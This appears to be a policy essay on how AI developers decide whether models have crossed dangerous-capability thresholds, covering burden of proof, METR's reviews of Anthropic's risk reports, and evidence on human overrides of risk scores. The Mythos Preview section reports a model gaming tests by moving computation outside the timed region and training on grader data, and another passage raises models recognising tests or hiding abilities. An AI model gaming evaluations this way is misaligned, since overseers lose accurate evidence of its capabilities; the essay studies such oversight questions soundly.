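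In this case, a miss on any benchmark would probably have changed the outcome, since one miss had been enough to clear earlier models. The margin could be small, however. OpenAI had called the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, "very capable" in cybersecurity but cleared it because it did not operate consistently enough. On the consistency benchmark, the older model scored 87% and the newer one 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three attempts in 102, which could easily be chance. That benchmark gave little reason to think the newer model was much more capable, yet OpenAI cleared only the older one. Any yes-or-no decision based on a gradual quantity will produce cases like this, which is a reason not to read a change of treatment as a discovery about the model.

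The distinction quickly got lost in public. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", although the company wrote in its own post that it lacked definitive evidence. OpenAI also did not apply the formula everywhere. The same system card treats the model as High in biology and cybersecurity but states flatly that it does not reach High in AI self-improvement, the area closest to Anthropic's threshold for AI research. In March, OpenAI extended the High cybersecurity safeguards to a general-purpose model for the first time (*GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, 2026).

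Later evidence can turn a provisional designation into a finding. OpenAI first assessed that its model Astra "might reach" the Critical level in cybersecurity. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published that September, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet it. By then experts had seen the model find unknown flaws in a hardened browser and chain them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. By November it was reporting findings in areas where it had once written "treat as". Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes OpenAI's determination that Astra and Sol both "meet" the High threshold in biology and chemistry, and that Astra, but not Sol, meets it for AI self-improvement.

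### One missing step

The burden of proof can also fall on the claim that a threshold has been crossed, without anyone deciding that it should. Many thresholds describe an end state, such as a model that enables a team to build a new kind of biological weapon. To show that a model has reached that state, evaluators need evidence about every step towards it, but they can conclude that it has not by finding just one step the model cannot do.

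This inference is sound if the step is necessary and the model cannot do it. OpenAI reasonably relied on it when it cleared models that missed a canary threshold. The inference becomes unreliable when evaluators know only that nobody has shown the model can do the step. For biological weapons, some step will always remain undemonstrated, because it would be unethical to test whether a model can help people build and use one. Evaluators have to rely on knowledge tests, planning exercises and trials of separate parts, and they can always in good faith describe such evidence as suggestive but insufficient.

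Small errors also accumulate. Suppose a threat has eight necessary steps, and evaluators clear a model if they conclude that it cannot do at least one of them. For each step, they have a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that a capable model cannot do it. If the errors are independent, evaluators will wrongly clear about 34% of the models that have crossed the threshold (1 − 0.95⁸). This is the "believe the negative" rule from medicine, with eight tests instead of two.

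Poor elicitation is one source of such errors. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) describes cybersecurity tests on which Meta's model did badly. When other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, performance on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman thinks the model still lacked dangerous capabilities, but that Meta's tests could not have shown this.

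Anthropic's recent determinations about novel weapons rest on missing steps. Its CB-1 threshold concerns help with known chemical or biological weapons for people with basic technical backgrounds. Its CB-2 threshold concerns novel weapons, and a model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of the extremely specialized experts the project would otherwise need. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 had crossed CB-1 but not CB-2, and later concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not crossed CB-2 either.

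For Mythos 5.1, the conclusion depended mostly on the model's failure to provide strategic judgment, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance when people tested it. A weapons project would need all of these, and the conclusion is probably right. But it came from perhaps fewer than ten experts, of whom three gave feedback on chemical weapons. In one automated test, on designing RNA sequences, the model had a budget of a million tokens (the units of text that models process), worth about $50. Human participants had two to three hours, which would cost several hundred dollars at a specialist's pay. The model might have done better with more resources, so the small budget may explain some of what looked like a lack of skill.

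Anthropic nevertheless added protections for Mythos 5 in response to both thresholds. It had also acted cautiously with Opus 4, but in that case it left open whether the model had crossed the threshold, whereas it concluded that Mythos 5 had not. Protecting a model despite that conclusion is consistent, but the CB-2 protections did not follow from any finding, so Anthropic could presumably withdraw them at its own discretion. Developers could reduce that discretion by committing to protective measures at intermediate warning levels, before a model reaches the end state.

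It is unclear whether an upward-only rule would have forbidden the CB-2 conclusions, because experts who question a model and grade its answers are both running a test and exercising judgment. If their grades count as the test result, "not crossed" follows from the test. If the grades count as judgment and the automated tests are inconclusive, the rule would have required a developer with a cautious default to declare both models "crossed".

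### What would change the developer's mind

Stein-Perlman's main complaint is that companies do not explain how they get from results to conclusions, or which results would change their conclusions. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet "consistently or completely" help with the key bottleneck stages of making weapons of mass destruction. It did not say how consistent or complete the help would have to be, and a model could improve a great deal while that sentence remained true. OpenAI placed its models on the cusp of High in biology, although by Stein-Perlman's account o3 matched or beat the experts on three of its four tests and nearly saturated the fourth. Anthropic repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but this does not show that Sonnet 4 was safe.

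Those complaints are about findings of "not crossed", but a finding of "cannot rule out" has the same defect if the developer does not say what evidence would rule the capability out. GPT-5.3-Codex is a partial exception. OpenAI published the tests it had used to clear earlier models, which failed them, and its list of what the benchmarks omit suggests what evidence could reverse the determination. For example, repeated failures against networks with active defenders would be a reason to think the model was not High after all.

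Both kinds of reasoning apply to Anthropic's threshold for AI research. Substitution is an end state, so finding one kind of work that the models cannot do is enough to conclude that it has not been reached. Acceleration is a rate, and a single missing ability cannot rule it out. A full test is also free of the ethical barrier that exists with weapons, since Anthropic's staff use the models for research every day.

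### How the cost of error affects the evidence required

Philosophers of science have long discussed the idea that the stakes should influence how much evidence is enough. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that how strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, he said we need much more confidence to accept that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than to accept that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be, before the first atomic explosion, that it would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction.

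On this view Anthropic was entitled to demand strong evidence before releasing Opus 4 under its older protections. But Rudner's argument applies to both kinds of mistake. A finding of "crossed" that would stop a valuable project for a year also requires more evidence than one that would only add a filter. And because the argument concerns how much evidence is enough, it gives no reason to ignore evidence for "not crossed", however strong it is.

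Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists should report probabilities rather than accept or reject hypotheses, and leave the decisions to whoever has to act. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might be given to children or to animals. The two uses require different levels of confidence that the batch is safe, and the scientist may not know how the batch will be used.

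A capability determination has the same problem, because one label triggers several measures, and some waste more than others if they turn out to be unnecessary. Suppose a filter and a delay would each prevent 50 units of harm if the model has crossed the threshold. If it has not, the filter wastes 1 unit and the delay wastes 20. The filter is then worthwhile if the probability of crossing is above about 2% (1/51), and the delay only if it is above about 29% (20/70). At 10%, the developer should install the filter and not delay. It could easily explain that decision by publishing the 10% estimate, but not by publishing only "crossed" or "not crossed".

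A ban on downgrades would also look odd under Jeffrey's proposal, because experts would revise a probability up or down as evidence came in, and caution would affect only the decision about how to act on it. Rudner had anticipated this reply and objected that a scientist who reports a probability of 10% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 10%. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of confidence is different from accepting a claim about it. That seems right, but experts who cannot defend "crossed" or "not crossed" may not be able to defend "10%" either.

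Heather Douglas made a more damaging objection in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). Inductive risk is the philosopher Carl Hempel's term for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas argued that scientists take such risks long before they have a probability to report, when they choose methods and classify data. One of her examples was a study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Pathologists examined the same liver slides on three occasions between 1978 and 1990 and disagreed about how many tumors were cancerous. Someone has to decide how to classify the borderline slides, and counting them as cancer makes regulators less likely to overlook a danger but more likely to restrict something harmless.

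Capability tests involve many choices like that one. When OpenAI assesses whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts a refusal as a correct answer, so that refusals cannot hide an ability. It also gives models 12 attempts at each hacking puzzle and counts any success. Such choices can change a score a lot. Stein-Perlman reports that Google DeepMind first scored a model at about 0.15 on its AI research test by allowing one attempt per task, then recalculated with several attempts and got about 0.72.

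So the test verdict is not neutral even before experts apply their judgment. If the scoring already leans toward "crossed", an upward-only rule adds more caution, and the experts who designed the scoring could not correct for the lean, even though they know about it best. The rule also does not stop a developer that wants a model cleared from choosing a scoring method that makes a "crossed" result less likely.

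Douglas later argued in *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009) that values may help determine how much evidence is enough but should not take the place of evidence. A developer can demand very strong evidence for "not crossed" and stay within that limit. But if "crossed" is meant to describe the model, a developer arguably exceeds the limit when it refuses to count its experts' contrary evidence, however strong. It could avoid this objection by defining "crossed" as "we are applying the safeguards", but then it should not present the determination as a finding about what the model can do.

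### The precautionary principle

Anthropic and OpenAI both described their decisions as "precautionary", a word with a long history in environmental policy. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, contains a mild version of the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and activists issued in 1998, went further by putting the burden of proof on those who want to carry out an activity. A cautious default for capability determinations resembles the Wingspread version, since the developer has to show that its model has not crossed the capability threshold.

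Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, including doing nothing. Regulators who keep a drug off the market until its makers prove it safe also expose patients to the risk of dying without it. Sunstein thought people overlook this because they notice some risks and not others. The objection also applies to AI safeguards. OpenAI expects the protections on Astra to interrupt some legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity, so it cannot rule out that an attack will succeed because a defender could not use the model. A rule against any harm that OpenAI cannot rule out would therefore forbid releasing Astra with the safeguards as well as without them.

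Philosophers have answered Sunstein by narrowing the principle. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), Stephen Gardiner limited it to situations that meet John Rawls's conditions for choosing the option with the best worst case. Decision-makers must have no reliable probabilities, they must care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options must have possible outcomes that they cannot accept. Gardiner added that those outcomes must be realistic, not merely imaginable.

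Opus 4 comes close to meeting these conditions. Anthropic had no reliable estimate of the chance that the model could help someone build a weapon, the worst outcome was a mass-casualty attack, and Anthropic gave up little by adding a narrow filter. A long delay to AI research would be harder to justify this way, since many people care a great deal about what they would lose. If experts gather good evidence that the probability is very low, the first condition is no longer met and Gardiner's principle stops applying. A developer that followed the principle would therefore have to listen to experts who said "not crossed", if only to find out whether it still applied.

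Daniel Steel argues in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that precautions must be proportionate to the threat, which he takes to require consistency and efficiency. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle that justifies it does not also rule it out because of the harm it might cause. Efficiency means choosing the least costly of the precautions that meet this requirement. The consistency requirement answers Sunstein directly. If a developer requires only a slight suspicion of harm before it acts against a model, it must apply the same low bar to harm from its own safeguards, and drastic measures will often fail the consistency test.

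Steel's efficiency principle also applies after the safeguards are in place. Suppose Anthropic had completed its evaluation of Opus 4 and found good evidence that the older ASL-2 protections were enough. The principle would then have favored returning to them, because they were adequate and less burdensome. A rule that prevented Anthropic from acting on that evidence would have kept the more burdensome protections for no gain in safety.

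### A presumption that evidence can overturn

These arguments support acting cautiously while the evidence is inconclusive, and demanding more evidence for "not crossed" when missing a real crossing would do more harm, but they don't support a ban on downgrades. In law, this kind of caution is called a rebuttable presumption. In many countries, a court will presume that a person missing for seven years is dead, but the presumption ends if the person turns up alive. Anthropic took a similar approach when it activated protections for Opus 4, because it said it might withdraw them if its evaluation showed that the model had not crossed the threshold.

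An upward-only rule with a cautious default is closer to a conclusive presumption, which no evidence can overturn. Once the tests are saturated, only a better test could clear a model. Under English common law, for example, a child under seven could not commit a crime, even if the prosecution could show that the child understood what it was doing. Such a rule produces some wrong results, but it removes the need to trust anyone's assessment of the individual case.

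In the strictest version of the rule about guns, instructors tell people to keep treating a gun as loaded even after they have checked that it is empty. A careful check is excellent evidence, so the usual argument about the harm a mistake could do would not justify ignoring it. The instructors' reason is that people check carelessly or remember wrongly, and that pointing the gun somewhere else takes almost no effort. A ban on downgrades is similarly justified only if expert findings of "not crossed" are often wrong in ways the developer cannot detect, and if keeping unnecessary safeguards imposes little burden. The second condition is much more plausible for a narrow filter on biology questions than for a delay in development.

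## How judgment was used in determinations of 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's determinations on AI research give some evidence of how often expert findings of "not crossed" are wrong. The company made several between late 2025 and November 2026, and it relied on judgment for each because the tests did not settle the question. METR later examined two of the determinations with access to private material.

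### Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026

Anthropic was already relying on judgment rather than test scores when it released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. The capability threshold at the time was the ability to do an entry-level researcher's job. A score below 0.6 on one of the company's test suites, which consists largely of scaled-down versions of its researchers' own projects, would have ruled this out. Opus 4.5 scored 0.604. Anthropic still found that the model had not crossed the threshold, but warned that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 scored 0.612. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for that month, the person who designed the suite chose the 0.6 cutoff by judgment, so margins this small don't mean much.

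Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 reports that the model, using an experimental setup, achieved a 427-fold speedup in a task on optimizing low-level code. Anthropic estimates that a human expert would need about 40 hours to reach 300-fold. The model reached only 190-fold with the standard setup, so the usual tests may have understated its ability. On other tasks, it passed 66% of the complex tests for a new compiler, below the target of 90%, and fell short of a human expert on the hard version of a forecasting task. It also solved an average of 21.24 out of 45 difficult software problems, just under the half that Anthropic uses as a marker for a lower level of autonomy.

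The results of these tests are best read as inconclusive. Anthropic wrote that most of the automated tests were saturated, that it had not used them to rule the capability out, and that it would probably stop running them. If all of these were sound rule-out tests, a single failure would have been enough to clear the model, but Anthropic did not argue that.

The determination rested mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether there was a better than even chance that three months of work on tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model act as an agent) could turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the five who had said it was likely or already true. Several of them had given other answers that were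 hard to reconcile with this view, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic reported that all five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection, and it gave the final result as none out of 16.

The follow-up may not have changed the determination. Anthropic had not decided in advance how many yes answers would mean "crossed". It said only that it would expect many, from most areas of its research, and five out of 16 might also have fallen short of that. The respondents also said that the model had trouble revising its plans when it learned something new, lost track of context in large codebases, and could not manage a week of ambiguous work by itself.

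Anthropic called the case for "not crossed" "more tenuous than for any previous model" and thought it very likely that near-future models could cross the threshold. It also did most of what it would have had to do after a finding of "crossed". For such a finding, its policy required a security standard that already applied to Opus 4.6 and a written case that the company had reduced the risks from a misaligned model to an acceptable level. Anthropic published a report on those risks on February 10. A mistaken finding of "crossed" would therefore have added very little burden, so Anthropic had little practical reason to avoid one.

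### METR's review of the survey

The February Risk Report's section on automated research repeated the survey result and rated the risk of a catastrophe from such research "very low". METR reviewed that section, and Anthropic gave it the survey questions and other unpublished material. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the rating but finds that the evidence in the report is not enough to establish it.

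One significant problem was that the lowest answer available to staff was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 1% had to choose the same answer as someone who put it at 45%. If Anthropic wanted to act at any probability above 5%, it could not have learned from this survey whether its staff put the chance above or below that threshold, however many people responded. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1%", or letting people enter any percentage.

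METR considered some other faults minor, but they all pushed toward "not crossed". The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months, which might have led people to understate what the model could do. Anthropic also followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk. This was in effect a downward-only rule, because the conversations could reduce the number of yes answers but not increase it. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

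One of the five never directly answered the question again. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a no. METR proposed a more accurate summary, in which one participant gave no direct answer and the other fifteen put the chance below 50% after follow-up. METR dropped this complaint from the second version of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

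METR also doubted that people can accurately judge how much AI affects their work, because of its own controlled trials. In its 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster when the tools had made them 19% slower. This kind of error would lead staff to overrate a model, but the wording and the follow-up would lead them to underrate it, so it is hard to tell whether the survey overrated or underrated the model overall.

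The survey also left a gap in the argument because it had not asked whether models could accelerate research. The Risk Report applied a newer version of Anthropic's policy, which was concerned with models that could fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate, the work of large teams of top researchers. The survey was still relevant to automation, since a model that cannot replace one junior researcher cannot replace a whole team. But METR pointed out that research could speed up enormously without full automation if AI carried out all the experiments while humans only chose the direction. Anthropic's only direct evidence on acceleration was an early attempt to track the pace of improvement, which suggested, with low confidence, that progress had been fairly steady over the previous year.

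METR accepted the finding on Opus 4.6 because of evidence from outside the report. It had tested the model itself, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated an important field of research. So Anthropic's staff were probably right, but this only weakly supports the method, because staff who thought there was a 30% chance that the model could do the job would have given the same answers.

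### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Two months after Opus 4.6, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model. Its scores improved on all five research tasks listed in *Section 2* of an online summary of its system card. For example, the speedup on the low-level code task rose from 190-fold to 399-fold, and the compiler score rose from 66% to 77%. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the same results, notes that the model completed two of the three tasks that would take a human more than 40 hours.

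The model cheated in some of its attempts. In one task, it moved all the computation outside the part of the program that the test timed. In another, it found the data that the grader would use and trained on it. Anthropic excluded those attempts from the final scores, which was an obviously correct use of judgment to lower a test result. An upward-only rule would have to allow this, either as an exception or by treating the decision as part of the test.

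Anthropic also surveyed 18 staff members. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* quotes the system card's results: one thought the model could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on scaffolding. That is four or five people out of 18, depending on whether the groups overlap, compared with five out of 16 in the first answers about Opus 4.6. Staff therefore rated a far stronger model as no closer to replacing a junior colleague. The samples are too small for the difference to mean anything, but a survey that does not detect such a large jump is a poor way to decide when a model has crossed a capability threshold.

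Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticizes a separate survey question about productivity. It asks what exactly the question was and how long people spent answering it, and argues that if Anthropic did not think the survey meant much, it should have said so. The post also suggests that the company publish the estimates of particular senior people, with a precise definition of what they are estimating.

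Anthropic found that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, but held this view with less confidence than for any earlier model, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, another page of the online summary. To support the finding, the system card gave examples of the model falling short of Anthropic's research staff. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos the System Card*, objected that Anthropic had asked the wrong question, because the results were clearly consistent with a model that could not do the job but also seemed consistent with one that could. The dispute is about the burden of proof, since Mowshowitz wanted evidence that ruled out a crossing, beyond Anthropic's reasons to believe there had not been one.

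The most important new evidence concerned the pace of progress. Anthropic's capability index had begun rising 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, a range that includes a doubling. Anthropic attributed the change to human research rather than help from AI. Of all the judgments in this series, this one comes closest to the kind of downgrade that an upward-only rule is meant to prevent. But a threshold for automated research has to depend on what caused the speedup. If the rule had stopped experts from considering the cause, Anthropic would have had to count a speedup from hiring or better human ideas as automation.

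METR's later work partly supports Anthropic's explanation. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR judged that factors other than AI probably played a large role in the speedup in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of it by October 2026. April falls between those dates, so the explanation was probably right at first and became less accurate over the year.

A developer can also lower a determination by changing the test, as Anthropic did with one of its biology evaluations. In this trial, experts with PhDs write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus with a model's help, and graders count the critical failures out of a possible 18. Anthropic had registered that an average below 4.5 failures would be an important sign of growing capability. In the Opus 4.6 system card, it replaced that figure with 1.8, which it considered closer to the real obstacles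 in a laboratory. The change made no difference to Opus 4.6, which averaged 6.6. Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, so it would have met the original standard but was far from meeting the new one.

Anthropic consulted experts about the change and announced it two months before it published the Mythos Preview result, so there is no need to suspect bad faith. One trial would not have settled the determination anyway. But changing the threshold can have the same effect as overruling the result, and an upward-only rule covers only overruling.

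### The August 2026 Risk Report

By August, Anthropic had adopted the current threshold, which can be met if the pace of AI progress doubles. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August covers February to July. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code for Anthropic's products and systems. Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, says Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less conviction than before because its best task-based tests were saturated.

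The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its November review, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 15 was low, but thought that they had plausibly crossed the threshold, which it describes as an early warning.

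No existing measurement of AI progress is precise enough to separate 1.97 from 2. "Not crossed" was defensible as a best guess, since Anthropic thought the true factor was probably below 2, but it is harder to defend as a basis for action. If, for example, the private estimate implied a one-in-three chance that the factor was above 2, "not crossed" would be the right finding only if a miss was less than twice as bad as a false alarm. One definite consequence of finding "crossed" would have been compulsory outside review of any Risk Report with significant redactions, and an unnecessary review does little harm compared with missing a serious problem that a review would have caught.

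An expected doubling also meets the threshold, so a company whose indicator is at 1.97 and whose models keep getting better at research would need a reason not to expect the indicator to reach 2 soon. Anthropic might have had one, such as a belief that the recent speedup was temporary.

The published sentence did more harm than the determination itself, because readers could not tell from "not yet" whether the estimate was 1.2 or 1.97. Anthropic could have kept the same finding and published the estimate and its doubts, which would have given outsiders most of the warning in August.

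Anthropic arranged some outside scrutiny even though it had not made a finding of "crossed". On August 12, two days before it published the report, it gave METR access to internal data. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz points out that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, could also have requested an external review but had not. He complains more broadly that Anthropic concedes versions of several objections in the report but does not change its conclusions.

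Anthropic treated uncertainty differently elsewhere in the same report. It raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The limitations it lists for that section are mostly things it might not know. Models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, those abilities might change suddenly with scale, and models might recognize tests more often than it thinks. Anthropic therefore raised the misalignment rating because of doubt, but it didn't change the research determination because of its doubt about a factor of 2. This may be partly because a risk rating has several levels, so Anthropic could raise it by one level without claiming that a threshold had been crossed, whereas the research determination has only two possible answers.

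METR also reviewed the misalignment section. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work relatively lightweight because they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but did neither.

The risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons also got worse, because Anthropic had discovered that a classifier it used as a safeguard had contained a gap for eleven months. This was a failure of protection and isn't evidence of how well the company judges capabilities. But a reassuring conclusion had been wrong all that time without the developer noticing, and that kind of error would justify restricting downgrades.

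### METR's estimate and the finding of November 10

METR published its assessment of Anthropic's research on November 5. It had interviewed staff and seen internal training data and benchmark scores for unreleased models, but had not tried those models itself. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

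News coverage such as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) led with the figure of "around twice as quickly". METR's view was much less precise: it said that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising. This range describes the team's judgment and did not come from a statistical calculation, although Mowshowitz (2026) calls it a confidence interval in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

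The capability index was inconclusive on whether the pace of progress had doubled. In METR's main analysis, the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a calculated confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. Anthropic had also gone through a relatively slow period before late 2025, which could make the later speedup look larger than it was. However, the newest unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump.

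The cause was also uncertain. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute, and its subjective estimate was that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

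Cotra compared METR's findings with Anthropic's policy and concluded that the threshold appeared to have been crossed. That conclusion depends on how the policy is read. Cotra's summary compares the current pace with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, but the policy also requires a comparison with the pace Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions. If that means the pace today's staff and computing power would achieve alone, METR's central figures are below the threshold. With a doubled pace and 80% of the increase due to AI, other factors would have raised the pace to 1.2 times the old one, and AI would be multiplying that pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. If the pace had tripled, the same calculation would give 3/1.4, or about 2.1.

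Few people outside Anthropic can see the redacted evidence needed to settle this. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers accelerate. Sam McCandlish, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check, and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. With the redactions in place, METR's expert judgment became the main check on Anthropic's, and METR wrote that readers would have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

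Independent experts had also underestimated the speedup. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration either. None of them had a model to release. So if expert judgment does lean toward "not crossed", a possible reason besides a developer's self-interest is that people expect the near future to resemble the recent past. In that case, outside reviewers would be only a partial remedy.

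In the first week of November, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and said it was not relying on what it had observed from current ones. The index alone was inconclusive, so judgment raised the determination, and Anthropic used the word "expect" in the policy as intended. Anthropic has still not found that its existing models double the pace of research. The public record does not show whether METR's assessment, published five days before the amended filing, prompted the change.

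OpenAI's findings on AI self-improvement apply to individual models, so it could clear Sol in November while finding that Astra had reached its High threshold. Anthropic's November finding concerns the pace of a whole company, so clearing one model would make little sense while the others kept driving the same acceleration.

### What an upward-only rule would have changed

The table applies an upward-only rule with a cautious default. Under the opposite default, the rule would have permitted everything Anthropic did, because no verdict was clearly above the threshold.

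| Determination | Test verdict | Anthropic's finding | Finding under the rule | How the rule's finding looks now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, late 2025 | Inconclusive: just over the rule-out score | Not crossed | Crossed | Probably a false alarm |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Inconclusive: most tasks saturated | Not crossed | Crossed | Probably a false alarm |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Inconclusive: index slope up 1.86 to 4.3 times | Not crossed | Crossed | Unclear, since human research explains part of the rise |
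| Models of July 15, August 2026 report | Inconclusive: one indicator at 1.97 | Not crossed | Crossed | Plausibly correct, 88 days before Anthropic's own finding |
| November 10, 2026 | Inconclusive: index up 1.9 times | Crossed, on expected progress | Crossed | Same finding |

The rule would have produced a finding before August, but not necessarily an earlier warning. If Anthropic had declared "crossed" for Opus 4.5 and every later model, the August determination would have looked the same as the earlier ones, and readers would have had no reason to think anything had changed.

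The rule gives a better result if it considers only the pace of progress, not the saturated tasks. In February, Anthropic's best estimate was that progress had been steady, so the rule would have allowed "not crossed". It would first have required "crossed" in April, when the slope of the index rose. That might have been a false alarm, but it would have been based on new evidence, and it would have come seven months before Anthropic reached the same finding.

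## What happens in other fields when people override scores

Anthropic's determinations are too few, and the right answers too uncertain, to show whether experts improve on scores when they overrule them. Criminologists have much better data. Probation officers have overruled risk scores tens of thousands of times, and police records later showed who was arrested again. Most of these overrides raised the risk level, and they generally made the predictions worse.

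### The broken leg

The standard argument for letting people overrule a formula comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, in *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?* (1957). In his example, a sociologist's equation gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the movies tonight, but then the sociologist learns that the professor has just broken a leg. Any sensible person would overrule the equation. Broken legs are so rare that the data behind it contained none, but everyone knows that someone who has just broken a leg is unlikely to go out.

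This override is justified because the new fact is decisive and the formula leaves it out. It would be justified whether it raised or lowered the prediction, and in Meehl's example it lowers it. Anthropic also lowered a score when it discarded the attempts in which Claude Mythos Preview had cheated. A strict upward-only rule would forbid both corrections.

Meehl thought cases that justify overriding a score were rare, and that clinicians believed they saw them far too often. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), he suggested checking how often clinicians are right when they insist that a particular case is different.

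*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) combined 136 studies that compared predictions about health and behavior made by clinicians, who weighed the information themselves, with predictions made by formulas. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33–47% of the studies, while clinicians were substantially better in only 6–16%. More experienced clinicians did not close the gap.

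The clinicians in those comparisons had to judge every case, but someone who can override scores can accept most of them and change only a few. That person could be right about those few even if they are worse than the formula overall, so whether overrides help has to be tested separately.

### Probation officers who raise the risk level

Federal probation officers in the United States score each person they supervise on 15 items, such as criminal history, employment and drug use. The total places the person in one of four risk levels. Officers can move the person to a higher or lower level if they give a reason and a supervisor approves.

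*Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* (Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, 2016) followed 58,524 people for at least a year after their first assessment. Officers overrode the score in 9.4% of cases, and only 2% of those overrides lowered the risk level. The table shows the share of people arrested within 12 months.

| Level according to the score | Officer kept the level | Officer raised it to "high" |
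|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Low/moderate | 10.9% | 10.8% |
| Moderate | 21.0% | 21.0% |
| High | 32.0% | – |

The officers' choices produced about the same results as choosing people at random would have. Police later arrested about one in 24 of the 1,272 people whom officers moved from "low" to "high". The arrest rate for violent crimes was 0.6% both for people whom officers kept at "low" and for those they moved to "high", compared with 8.7% for people whose scores were high.

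The officers probably had little or no useful information beyond the score, though extra supervision could have hidden a small difference. They contacted the people they had moved from "low" to "high" about three times a month, compared with once a month for other low-risk people, and were also more likely to arrange treatment for them. If this prevented crimes, a correct override would look like a mistake. But the extra supervision would have had to cut the arrest rate from 32% to 4% in one group, to 11% in another and to 21% in a third, matching the rate for the original level each time.

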